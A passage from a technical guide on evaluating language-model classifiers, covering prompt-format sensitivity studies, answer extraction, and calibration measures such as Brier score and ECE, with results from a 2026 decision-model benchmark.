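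Computing RStd over rotations removes this distortion but can create another, because a rotation may move "all of the above" to the top of the list, where it refers to nothing. The evaluator can reword the option as "all of these options" or leave such questions out of the reordering test.

Text classification has the same problem even without such options. If the airport prompt always lists the classes in the same order, the recall at B is the recall for "partly complies". That class is probably harder to recognise than a plain refusal, so RStd would be high even for a model with no letter preference. Rotating the class names through the letters on a few hundred labelled items separates class difficulty from letter preference, because a difficult class stays difficult at every letter, while a letter preference affects whichever class is listed at that letter.

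## Instructions, layout and examples in the prompt

Even with the options in a fixed order, the evaluator can write the rest of the prompt in many ways. For the airport item, the choices include:

| Part of the prompt | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Classify the chatbot's reply." | "Which description fits the reply?" |
| Labels | the prompt lists all four | the prompt lists none |
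| Layout | "Reply: …" | "REPLY - …" |
| Solved examples | none | two for each class |
| Chat markers | plain text | text inside a user turn |

Most of these choices don't change the task, but omitting the labels does, because the model then has to guess which words the evaluator will accept. Studies of prompt sensitivity often mix changes to the task with changes that leave it the same. One of the five prompt variants in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) has no instruction and ends with "The answer is:", while another asks for step-by-step reasoning. A difference in accuracy between those two could come from the missing instruction or the added reasoning, so an evaluator can learn little from it about the effect of wording.

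### Colons, capitals and spaces

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, kept the words fixed and varied only the layout. Their program, FormatSpread, changes the separators after field names, the spacing between fields, the capitals, and the numbering of options. It then searches for the best and worst formats and reports the distance between them:

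$$\text{spread} = \max_{p}\, \text{acc}(p) - \min_{p}\, \text{acc}(p)$$

The researchers tested prompt formats on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, each with an instruction and one or five solved examples. With only ten random formats per task, the median gap between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points across the LLaMA-2 and Falcon models, and the largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. For GPT-3.5, they searched 320 formats and found a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

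In one task, Sclar and colleagues had a model sort short passages into four types of stereotype. When they took the label from the model's probabilities, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing would give 25%, so the format with colons must have pushed the model towards particular wrong labels. When they scored the written text instead, accuracy was 61.2% with the colons and 33.2% without them. A layout that works well for one way of getting the label may therefore work badly for the other.

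Spreads were generally larger for written text, with medians of 12 to 28 points depending on the model. This was partly because the format changed how often a model wrote a valid label. For the Falcon models, the share of replies with a valid label had a correlation above 0.93 with accuracy.

No format was best for every model. When LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least two points with one format, the other model won by at least two points with a different format 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both results were statistically significant. Improving a format one small change at a time doesn't work well. Over two successive changes, accuracy rose both times or fell both times in about a third of cases, as it would if the three results were in random order.

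### Which changes reorder a ranking

*When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) examines how changes to the prompt and scoring method affect a ranking of eleven models on MMLU. Some changes moved a model by up to eight places. The disruptive changes were reordering the options, changing the symbols that labelled them, and scoring full answers instead of letters. Replacing A to D with common symbols such as "$" and "&" lowered every model's accuracy, and about 69% of the pairs of models kept their relative order.

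Small changes of wording had little effect. Removing the subject's name from the instruction, or ending with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:", left more than 90% of the pairs in the same order. This may be because both versions still listed the options and ended where a letter should come next.

### Measurements on written answers

Those two studies relied mainly on probabilities and on models from 2023. Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025), in *SCORE*, had nine open instruction-tuned models write their answers under ten prompts per dataset. Besides accuracy, they measured a consistency rate, the share of pairs of prompts that lead to the same answer, averaged over the questions. If eight prompts lead to C and two to A, 29 of the 45 pairs match, which gives 64%. These are some of the results on MMLU-Pro:

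| Model | Mean accuracy | Lowest and highest | Consistency rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 72.8% | 69.5–73.9% | 79.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.7% | 54.8–68.3% | 72.0% |
| Mistral Large 123B | 63.6% | 49.9–68.5% | 70.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.4% | 33.3–48.6% | 47.9% |

Much of the range comes from a single prompt, which told the model to answer with "only a single letter" and then to conclude with a sentence naming the best answer. Llama 3.1 70B scored at least 63.6% with each of the other nine prompts, so leaving this one out shrinks the range from 13.5 points to less than five. Nalbandyan and colleagues call the drop in score curious and exclude the prompt from further analysis. Its two instructions contradict each other, and the extractor may have missed bare letters. The prompt also discourages reasoning, whereas four of the others invite it.

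Like the flip rate, the consistency rate needs a baseline from repeated runs of the same prompt. With one prompt, a temperature of 0.7 and five random seeds, Llama 3.1 70B had a consistency rate of 74.8%, barely above its 72.0% across prompts. Qwen2 72B had a rate of 86.9% with one prompt and 72.2% across prompts, so changing the prompt made a clearer difference.

Newer commercial models are still sensitive to some changes. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the questions of six multiple-choice tests for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models. The figures below show how many points each model lost, on average over the tests, under the worst change of each kind:

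| Model | Typos and spacing within the text | Spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

Paraphrases were nearly harmless for every model except GPT-5. GPT-4o wrote them, and it may have made the questions clearer by standardising the language. Typos hurt every model, but in a labelling task they usually come from the text itself, which the evaluator doesn't control. The main weakness of Llama 3.1 8B was padding around the prompt, which the evaluator can control. A single change of any kind altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases.

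Romanou and colleagues also split the variance of right and wrong answers into a part due to the items and a part due to the prompts. If $p_i$ is the share of prompts under which item $i$ comes out right, and $\bar{p}$ is the average of these shares, the prompt's part of the variance is:

$$\Pi = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} p_i (1 - p_i)}{\bar{p}\,(1 - \bar{p})}$$

Suppose that 70 of 100 items are always right, 20 are always wrong, and 10 are right under half of the prompts. Accuracy is then 75%, and $\Pi$ is 0.025 / 0.1875, or about 13%. The researchers found that $\Pi$ was roughly half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These are upper bounds, because each model answered each version only once and some answers would have changed even if the prompt had stayed the same.

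### Prompts that never ask for the label

Results can also be unstable because the prompt doesn't specify what the evaluator wants. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on the base and instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA-3.1-8B, LLaMA-3.2-3B and LLaMA-2-13B. The datasets were SST2 (film reviews labelled positive or negative), AG News (four topics) and MMLU.

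Each dataset had ten minimal and ten explicit prompts. A minimal prompt for SST2 is the review followed by "All in all, the film was", which a model might well continue with "great". An explicit SST2 prompt asks for the sentiment and gives "negative" and "positive" as the only options. The minimal prompts for MMLU end with phrases such as "I think it is" and never ask for a letter.

The researchers scored every prompt in two ways. One was a next-token readout over the labels. The other let the model write up to 50 tokens and searched them for a label, and a reply that contained no label or more than one counted as wrong. These are some of the mean accuracies, with the standard deviation over the ten prompts in parentheses:

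| Model and dataset | Method | Minimal prompts | Explicit prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base LLaMA-3.1, SST2 | readout | 69.2% (7.3) | 85.4% (4.3) |
| Base LLaMA-3.1, MMLU | readout | 43.6% (14.4) | 57.0% (0.6) |
| Tuned LLaMA-3.1, MMLU | readout | 51.2% (20.7) | 68.9% (0.7) |
| Tuned LLaMA-3.1, SST2 | written | 14.2% (15.4) | 91.3% (1.3) |
| Tuned LLaMA-3.1, AG News | written | 8.6% (14.2) | 68.0% (5.2) |
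| Base LLaMA-3.2, SST2 | readout | 82.6% (5.1) | 77.6% (11.9) |
| Base LLaMA-2, AG News | readout | 60.5% (7.6) | 49.4% (3.8) |
| Base LLaMA-2, SST2 | written | 3.2% (3.4) | 0.2% (0.3) |

On MMLU, asking for a letter removed nearly all the variation in the readout of both LLaMA-3.1 models. On SST2 with minimal prompts, the tuned model's written answers scored 14.2% because it mostly wrote something other than exactly one of the two label words. Its readout was right on 84.8% of the reviews with the same prompts, so it hadn't misjudged most of them.

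In the other rows, explicit prompts made the readout on AG News less accurate than minimal ones did for all three base models, and LLaMA-3.2 and LLaMA-2 also lost accuracy on SST2. Pecher and colleagues suspect problems with the dataset and the models. The prompts may also have contributed, because they call the fourth topic "technology" although the class also covers science. After tuning, the pattern reversed for LLaMA-2, whose readout on AG News was 70.4% accurate with explicit prompts and 61.6% with minimal ones.

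The extraction rule probably explains the 0.2% in the last row. The program rejects any reply that contains both "positive" and "negative", and a base model that writes "positive" may then generate another review and label that one "negative".

### Label probabilities and what the layers contain

The same study asked whether an evaluator can recognise a good prompt from the probabilities that it gives to the labels. With minimal prompts, these were often between 0.00001 and 0.001, so the label mass was tiny. Across prompts, the correlation between label probability and accuracy was 0.757 for LLaMA-3.1, 0.532 for LLaMA-3.2 and 0.337 for LLaMA-2. (The paper calls these values logits, but they are probabilities after softmax.)

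Label probabilities predict accuracy better among prompts of one style than between styles. For base LLaMA-3.1 on AG News, the minimal prompts with above-average label probabilities gave each label a probability of about 0.0002 and reached 75.0% accuracy. The explicit prompts with above-average label probabilities gave each label about 0.10 but reached 65.7%. Label probabilities can therefore help an evaluator discard the worst of several similar prompts, but not choose between styles.

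To see whether the missing information was present inside the models, the researchers trained linear probes. A probe is a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to predict the class from one layer's internal values. With minimal prompts, probes on the middle layers were almost as accurate as they were with solved examples in the prompt. Accuracy peaked around layer 20, then fell to about chance in the last layers. LLaMA-2 was the exception, as its probe accuracy declined much earlier and stayed near chance on MMLU.

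Pecher and colleagues conclude that the models can solve the task internally and that an unclear prompt mainly affects the output. The probes only partly support the first claim. Because they were trained on labelled data, they show that the class can be recovered from the layer, but not that the model had identified the task. The drop in the last layers is also hard to interpret. A next-token readout is itself a linear comparison of the final layer's values, and it was right on 85.4% of SST2 with explicit prompts, so the information must still have been there. The probes may have failed for technical reasons.

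### Solved examples as a remedy

Solved examples show the model which labels exist and in what form to give them, even if the instruction doesn't. Pecher and colleagues added two per class to the minimal prompts, with these results for tuned LLaMA-3.1:

| Dataset and method | No examples | Two per class |
|---|---|---|
| SST2, readout | 84.8% (4.0) | 95.1% (0.4) |
| SST2, written | 14.2% (15.4) | 58.1% (22.1) |
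| MMLU, readout | 51.2% (20.7) | 66.7% (2.4) |
| MMLU, written | 39.2% (16.5) | 63.9% (3.9) |
| AG News, written | 8.6% (14.2) | 78.0% (2.7) |

They describe solved examples as the most consistent remedy, about as effective as contextual calibration and usable without access to probabilities. The results were less consistent for base models. On SST2, the examples lowered the readout accuracy of base LLaMA-3.2 from 82.6% to 56.6% and raised the deviation of base LLaMA-3.1 from 7 points to 20. On MMLU with explicit prompts, the accuracy of base LLaMA-3.2's written answers fell from 34.0% to 1.7%, while its readout accuracy reached 49.5%. The model probably kept writing further examples, with further letters, after its answer. Cutting the reply at the first line break would avoid this.

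The study also recommends combining solved examples with explicit prompts, but only its MMLU results support this. On SST2 and AG News, adding examples to the explicit prompts left the label probabilities almost unchanged in every model. Tuned LLaMA-3.1, for instance, gave "negative" an average probability of 0.3657 without examples and 0.3666 with them. Adding several reviews to a prompt would normally change the probability more than this, so the examples may never have reached the models in those runs.

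The content of the examples seems to matter less than their form. Alzahrani and colleagues replaced them with trivial questions or questions from other subjects, and accuracy and rankings changed only slightly. They also report losses of 12 to 28 points when all five examples had the same answer letter, but this comparison is probably unfair, because the baselines appear to cover all of MMLU while the altered runs cover three difficult subjects. On those subjects, Mistral 7B scored about 39% without examples and between 35% and 43% with examples that all had the same answer letter.

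Examples also require new layout choices, such as which character separates them. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) changed only that character. On MMLU, scores with the best and worst separators differed by 18 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 24 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 29 for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct.

### Chat markers

Tuned models are trained with chat markers throughout their later training, but papers disagree on whether adding the chat template to the prompt improves accuracy. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026), the template raised the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on multiple-choice items from 84.5% to 91.0%, and from 33.5% to 80.5% when symbols replaced the English answers. An answer counted as right only if it was the most probable token in the whole vocabulary, so much of this gain could come from a rise in label mass. *Programs-of-Layers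 in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) found lower accuracy with the template on all six models tested.

The readout may explain part of the disagreement. In experiments by Pecher and colleagues using minimal prompts on MMLU, the chat template raised the score of tuned LLaMA-3.1's written answers from 39.2% to 68.6% but lowered that of its readout from 51.2% to 47.8%. With the template, tuned LLaMA-2's readout scored 49.1% on SST2, 22.2% on MMLU and 24.7% on AG News, with zero deviation across the ten minimal prompts. These results are typical of a model that gives every item the same label. LLaMA-2 tends to open its replies with a space, so the program probably read the probabilities one token too early.

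### How much of the sensitivity belongs to the model

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that the scoring method creates much of the reported sensitivity to prompts. They tested seven models with twelve prompt templates per benchmark. When they compared the likelihoods of the options, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model wrote its answers and another language model compared them with the correct ones, the standard deviation was half a point. The templates also ranked four open models more consistently, with the average rank correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

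This comparison changed two things at once, since the likelihood scores never used the written answers. The result therefore favours written answers over likelihood, but doesn't show that a language model has to grade them. On mathematics problems, careful rules for comparing expressions gave results as stable as the judge's.

Individual answers were less stable than the averages. People, rather than an automatic scorer, graded Gemma-2's replies to 50 questions from each multiple-choice test under all twelve templates. Gemma-2 was either right under every template or wrong under every template on 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, but on only 52% of the harder GPQA-Diamond questions.

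Minimal prompts account for almost all of the variation in LLaMA-3.1's readout on MMLU, but they don't explain the large spreads that Sclar and colleagues found in FormatSpread. Pecher and colleagues list FormatSpread among the studies whose prompts lack instructions, but its prompts included each task's instruction along with solved examples.

Even with explicit prompts, which name the labels, a change in wording can change the model's answer in close cases, just as a change in option order can. Different wordings may also lead the model to separate the classes differently. Tuned LLaMA-3.2 had a deviation of 13.4 points on AG News over ten explicit prompts, so a smaller model can remain unstable even when the prompt names every label. According to the review of earlier work in *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026), instruction tuning alone raises average performance but leaves most of the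 sensitivity in place.

Some evidence suggests that good prompts are also stable. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) found across 132,000 prompt variations that the scores of prompts with higher average performance varied less when the style changed. This is partly because scores close to 100% have little room to vary.

### Reporting results over several prompts

Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting a range of performance over plausible formats. Suppose an evaluator writes five explicit prompts for the airport task, all with the same class definitions, and runs two models on the same labelled items. The numbers are invented:

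| Prompt | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 81% |
| 2 | 83% | 82% |
| 3 | 85% | 82% |
| 4 | 71% | 80% |
| 5 | 82% | 80% |
| Mean | 81% | 81% |
| Lowest and highest | 71–85% | 80–82% |
| Standard deviation, in points | 5.1 | 0.9 |

An evaluator who used only prompt 1 would report that X is three points better, and one who used only prompt 4 would report that Y is nine points better. X scores higher on four of the five prompts, but the means are equal. Prompt 4 needs a closer look, because if X's replies to it mostly lack a usable label, the problem may be in the extraction.

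A company that will run one fixed prompt can choose X with prompt 3, and Sclar and colleagues accept a single format for such cases. The company should check the 85% score on new items, because it is the highest of five. If many people will write their own prompts, Y is the safer choice.

The evaluator should write the prompts before seeing any results and report how many there were, since the range can only grow as prompts are added. Sclar and colleagues expected that going from 10 to 20 formats would increase the range by at least five points on about 17% of tasks. The standard deviation depends less on the number of prompts. Results for minimal prompts should go in a separate row, because averaging them with results for explicit prompts mixes two different tasks.

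Without known labels, the evaluator can still report the consistency rate and the range of each class's share across prompts. If the estimated refusal rate ranges from 9% to 16% across five prompts, a three-point difference between two chatbots measured with different prompts is not evidence that one refuses more often. Measuring both chatbots with all five prompts would show whether the same one has the higher rate each time.

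## Label probabilities as confidence, with and without reasoning

A model may label two chatbot replies C (refuses), giving C barely more probability than B for the first reply and nearly all the probability for the second. The first label is more likely to be wrong, though the two look the same. Reporting a probability with each label can show this difference, provided that the probabilities match how often the labels are right.

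### What an evaluator does with the number

Some uses need only the order of the probabilities. An evaluator with 1,000 labelled replies and enough money for 100 human checks can send a person the 100 whose labels have the lowest probabilities. Even if every probability is too high, the evaluator will send the same 100 replies as long as they still rank lowest.

Other uses depend on the values themselves. Suppose that a company wants to flag refusals, that a false alarm costs $c_f$ and that a missed refusal costs $c_m$. If $p$ is the probability that a reply is a refusal, flagging it has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_f$, and letting it pass has an expected cost of $p\,c_m$. Flagging is cheaper when:

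$$p > \frac{c_f}{c_f + c_m}$$

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the company should flag every reply with a refusal probability above 0.2. This rule works only if about a fifth of the replies given a probability of 0.2 are refusals.

The same is true of estimated class shares. If a calibrated model gives "refuses" a probability of 0.2 on each of 100 replies, about 20 of them are refusals, even though "refuses" may never be the most probable label.

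### The Brier score and expected calibration error

The Brier score measures the distance between the probabilities and the correct answer. For one item with $K$ labels, it is:

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_k - t_k)^2$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of label $k$, and $t_k$ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. The score ranges from 0, when the correct label has probability 1, to 2, when a wrong label has probability 1.

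In the airport example, the next-token readout gave A 0.48, B 0.12, C 0.36 and D 0.04. If B is correct, the score is 0.48² + 0.88² + 0.36² + 0.04², or about 1.14. Giving each label 0.25 would have scored 0.75, which is better because lower scores mean less error.

Some researchers score only the confidence in the chosen label, as (confidence − 1)² if the label is right and confidence² if it is wrong. The airport item then scores 0.48², or about 0.23. Two Brier scores are comparable only if they are calculated with the same formula.

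Expected calibration error (ECE) needs many items. The evaluator sorts them into bins by the probability of the chosen label and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\, \left| \text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b \right|$$

The airport item, with a confidence of 0.48 and a wrong label, would fall in the lower bin of this invented set of 100 items:

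| Bin | Items | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 40 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Upper | 60 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.11.

Probabilities can have a perfect ECE without being useful. Consider two models that each get 70% of two-option questions right. The first always has a confidence of 0.7. The second has a confidence of 0.9 on half of the questions, where it is right 90% of the time, and 0.5 on the rest, where it is right half the time. Both have an ECE of zero, but only the second model's confidence helps identify which answers to check. Its Brier score is 0.34, against 0.42 for the first. The Brier score also depends on accuracy, so a lower score doesn't prove better calibration.

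Small samples inflate ECE. If each bin held only ten items with a confidence of 0.9, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.07 on average, because chance alone moves the accuracy of each bin. Evaluators therefore need several hundred labelled items to check calibration.

### Label tokens, written numbers and repeated samples

An evaluator can get probabilities for the labels in three ways. The first is the next-token readout with its restricted softmax. The second is to ask the model to write a number for each label. The third is to collect many replies at a temperature of 1 and count how often each label appears. For the airport item, they might give the following results. The readout is the one from earlier, and the other columns are also invented:

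| Label | Label tokens | Written numbers | 95 usable replies out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (complies) | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| B (partly complies) | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| C (refuses) | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| D (unclear) | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The label tokens' probabilities differ from the label frequencies in sampled replies because most replies begin with "Sure" and give the label later. If every reply were a single letter, the frequencies would approach those probabilities as the number of replies grew, and sampling would only add noise and computation.

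Label frequencies estimated from sampled replies are considerably noisy. For a true frequency $p$ and $n$ replies, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which for label B is about 0.05 with 95 replies and 0.15 with ten. A temperature below 1 would distort the frequencies by pushing them towards 0 and 1.

A model can write its probabilities for the labels in a single reply, and the evaluator doesn't need access to its next-token probabilities. But the written numbers are generated text, and a model may use the same number too often, as Qwen3-14B did in the forecasts that Guo and colleagues collected. If the numbers don't add up to one, the evaluator divides each by their sum.

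### Calibration before and after tuning

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that their larger models' letter probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. A version further trained on human feedback looked badly calibrated, but dividing its logits by 2.5 corrected most of the error.

This correction is called temperature scaling. With label logits $z_k$ and a temperature $T$, the new probabilities are:

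$$p_T(k) = \frac{\exp(z_k / T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j / T)}$$

A $T$ above 1 moves the probabilities closer together without changing their order, so the label stays the same. With two options and a $T$ of 2.5, a probability of 0.999 becomes about 0.94. The evaluator chooses $T$ using items with known labels. Removing a letter prior solves a different problem, since a model can be equally overconfident at every letter.

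OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 before and after training on human feedback. On part of MMLU, the expected calibration error (ECE) of its letter probabilities rose from 0.007 to 0.074, which means they became a less reliable measure of confidence after the training.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues suggested getting around this by asking the model to write out its confidence (*Just Ask for Calibration*, 2023). For models such as ChatGPT and GPT-4, this written confidence was usually better calibrated than the model's underlying probabilities, often with about half the ECE. The services did not return those probabilities, so the researchers estimated them from ten sampled replies. Their questions also had no lettered options. The result therefore supports written confidence over estimates from a few samples, but is weaker evidence that written confidence is better calibrated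 than probabilities read directly from option letters.

*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) tested 41 open models with up to 9 billion parameters and found that instruction tuning had an inconsistent effect on calibration. This newer evidence does not support a general rule that tuning harms calibration. The paper measured confidence as the probability of the label text that the model generated under greedy decoding, which differs from OpenAI's method.

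That measure makes sense only if the generated text is usually a valid label. Ganesh and colleagues therefore used it on just one of their datasets, a set of voice assistant requests with 60 short labels. They did not block invalid text or renormalise over the allowed labels, so they describe the result as an approximate measure of confidence.

### Thirty models on the same decisions

In October 2026, *System1-Arena* compared probabilities from current models on a much wider range of tasks. The benchmark contains 92,125 questions from 268 public sources. Of these, 78,362 require a judgement about a given input, such as whether a message is phishing or which category a support ticket belongs to. These questions cover 87 tasks, which are weighted equally in the averages. The other questions concern the actions of software agents, games and robots.

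The 30 models form three groups, and the researchers obtained the probabilities differently for each:

- Seven closed language models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, wrote a probability for every option in a JSON reply. The researchers divided the numbers by their sum and gave any missing option a zero.
- Thirteen open language models answered one question per prompt. The researchers read the probabilities of the label tokens where the answer starts and renormalised them. The labels were letters for choices, digits for points on a scale, and "yes" and "no" for yes-or-no questions. They also recorded the label mass to check the reading position.
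- Ten decision models, among them Jev and OpenAI's Decisions API, returned probabilities directly and wrote no text.

The researchers switched reasoning off where they could and otherwise used the lowest setting. One of the decision models has results only for the agent tasks, which leaves 29 models on the 87 judgement tasks. These are some of the results:

| Model | Source of probabilities | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score if always certain |
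|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | written, after reasoning | 81.1% | 0.232 | 0.378 |
| GPT-6 Luna | written | 71.2% | 0.461 | 0.576 |
| Gemma-4-31B | label tokens | 73.9% | 0.474 | 0.522 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | label tokens | 70.2% | 0.391 | 0.596 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | label tokens | 64.8% | 0.640 | 0.704 |
| gpt-oss-120b | label tokens, after reasoning | 71.8% | 0.534 | 0.564 |
| Decision-2.0-Vega-27B | decision model | 73.0% | 0.343 | 0.540 |
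| Jev 1.13 | decision model | 72.6% | 0.349 | 0.548 |
| OpenAI Decisions API | decision model | 68.6% | 0.424 | 0.628 |

For comparison, the last column gives the calculated Brier score of a model that puts all its probability on one option. Such a model would score 0 for each right answer and 2 for each wrong one, so its Brier score would be twice its error rate. The figure is approximate because the reference for some questions is a spread of annotators' answers instead of a single label.

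Gemma-4-31B was the most accurate open model, but its score was close to that of a model that is always certain. It gave its chosen option a probability of at least 0.999 on 87% of the questions. Its accuracy was 73.9%, so at least about 15% of these near-certain answers were wrong, even if all its answers to the other 13% of questions were wrong too. A calibrated model would get at most 0.1% of its near-certain answers wrong. The probabilities also make it hard to pick out questions for human review, because at least 87% of the questions fall on the same side of any threshold up to 0.999.

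Qwen3.8-27B was less accurate than the other model but had a lower Brier score, even though the researchers used the same readout for both. The quality of label-token probabilities therefore varies greatly between models, and an evaluator has to measure it for the model in use.

The results do not show whether written numbers are better than label tokens. Qwen3.8-27B had a lower Brier score than GPT-6 Luna, but Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest. These are different models with different prompts, and the closed ones answered all the questions about an input in one reply. A test of the method alone would need both label-token probabilities and written numbers from the same model.

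Specialised training may help more than the choice between these methods. Vega, a version of Qwen3.8-27B trained further for decisions, was 2.9 points more accurate than the original, and its Brier score was 0.048 lower. Microsoft-Decision-1 was 5.6 points more accurate than Qwen3.5-9B, and its Brier score was 0.091 lower. Such training can also make a model worse. CLM-v0.1-8B, another decision model, was 17.8 points less accurate than Qwen3-8B, the model it came from, and had a worse Brier score.

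The benchmark also showed limits to fast decisions. Forecasting was the hardest area for 25 of the 29 models. In one forecasting task, models predict which of three energy commodities will rise most in price over 90 days. The best decision model on this task, OpenAI's, scored 48.3%, compared with 61.6% for Claude Opus 5.5.

Accuracy on individual steps was also a poor predictor of success in longer tasks, where each decision affects the next. Vega, Jev and Qwen3.5-9B all got 67.8% of individual agent steps right, but they completed 26.5%, 17.4% and 5.7% of the longer tasks, respectively.

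### GPT-6 Luna behind two interfaces

OpenAI's Decisions API uses GPT-6 Luna, so *System1-Arena* in effect tested the same language model through two interfaces. In one it wrote its probabilities, and in the other the service returned them:

| | GPT-6 Luna, written | Decisions API |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all 87 tasks | 71.2% | 68.6% |
| Brier score, all 87 tasks | 0.461 | 0.424 |
| Accuracy, subjective judgements (4 tasks) | 69.0% | 38.3% |
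| Accuracy, safety and moderation (6 tasks) | 86.5% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy, routing (7 tasks) | 62.2% | 65.0% |
| Median time per request | 1,276 ms | 140 ms |

The service was nine times faster and had the better Brier score, but it was 2.6 points less accurate. The four tasks on subjective judgements account for about 1.4 of those points, and the gap on the other 83 tasks is about 1.2 points.

Refusals may explain part of the loss in accuracy on subjective and safety questions, which can contain offensive text. The Decisions API refuses some inputs, even when the user resends them. The researchers counted refused questions as wrong when measuring accuracy, but for the Brier score they treated each refusal as an even split between the options. A refused question with two options scores 0.5, close to the model's average, while a confident wrong answer scores up to 2. Frequent refusals would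 lower accuracy sharply but barely change the Brier score, which resembles the pattern here.

An evaluator who needs a label for every item should therefore count refusals before comparing Brier scores.

### Where to read the label when a model reasons first

When a model reasons before answering, the program has to read the next-token distribution where the final answer starts. OpenAI's gpt-oss models write a reasoning message and then a final message. *System1-Arena* allowed them up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning and read the label probabilities at the first token of the final message.

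These probabilities measure something different from those of a plain readout. If $x$ is the prompt and $r$ is the reasoning that the model happened to write, the readout gives $p(k \mid x, r)$. By then the reasoning has often named an answer, and the model only has to repeat it. The probability of reaching label $k$ over all the ways the reasoning could have gone is:

$$p(k \mid x) = \sum_{r} p(r \mid x)\, p(k \mid x, r)$$

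Suppose the labelling model reasons about the airport item ten times. In six attempts it concludes that the reply partly complies (label B), and in four that the reply refuses. Each time, the readout gives 0.98 to the label just reached and 0.02 to the other. An evaluator who runs the model once will therefore record a confidence of 0.98, whichever label it reaches. Averaging over the ten attempts gives B about 0.60, which describes the model's uncertainty better but takes ten times as much computation.

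The Brier scores of the gpt-oss models fit this account. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 0.534 and would have scored about 0.564 if it had been completely certain of every answer. For gpt-oss-20b, the figures were 0.589 and 0.626.

The researchers tested the effect of reasoning more directly on four open models that can answer with or without it. Each model wrote one piece of reasoning per question, up to 2,048 tokens long, without being told that the text would be cut. The researchers then cut copies of this text after 128, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, closed the reasoning section in each copy and read the label.

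With the longest budget, all four models became more accurate than they were without reasoning. For Qwen3.8-27B, the results were:

| | No reasoning | Up to 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70.2% | 75.6% |
| Average confidence in the chosen option | 81.4% | 97.4% |
| Brier score | 0.391 | 0.430 |

Confidence rose by 16 points and accuracy by 5.4, so the gap between them grew from about 11 points to 22. The Brier score worsened because each remaining error came with a higher probability. An evaluator who only needs labels would choose reasoning here, but one who wants to refer doubtful cases to a person might do better without it, or with a correction such as temperature scaling.

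Very short reasoning budgets lowered accuracy. With 128 tokens, DiffusionGemma fell from 69.7% to 56.3%, and Gemma-4-26B-A4B lost 4.6 points. An empty reasoning section lowered DiffusionGemma's accuracy by 13.5 points and Gemma's by 3.6 compared with switching reasoning off, so most of the loss was present before the models had written anything. In this setting the models tended to continue reasoning instead of answering, so the readout came at the wrong point. Turning reasoning off through the model's own setting is safer than inserting an empty section or stopping the model early.

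Results from the closed models suggest that reasoning doesn't have to ruin the probabilities. Claude Opus 5.5 had to reason before it answered, yet its Brier score was 0.232, far below the 0.378 that complete certainty would give. One possible reason is that a model can still write "0.7" after weighing both sides, whereas a label token that follows a stated conclusion gets a probability close to 0 or 1. Opus is also a stronger model, so the comparison can't show how much the written numbers contributed.

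### Services that return only a decision and a probability

In autumn 2026, several companies began selling decision models as a service. TypeSafe AI launched Jev on 14 September. OpenAI's Decisions API was in public beta by early October and, according to OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026), became generally available on 22 October. Willison (2026), in *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, notes that the two support the same three types of question. *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026) describes what OpenAI's service returns for each, and the airport item could take any of these forms:

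| Type | Airport version | What the service returns |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate | "The chatbot refused the request." | the probability that this is true |
| Choice | complies, partly complies, refuses, unclear | one of the listed options |
| Score | how much the chatbot helped, on four described levels | a rating on those levels |

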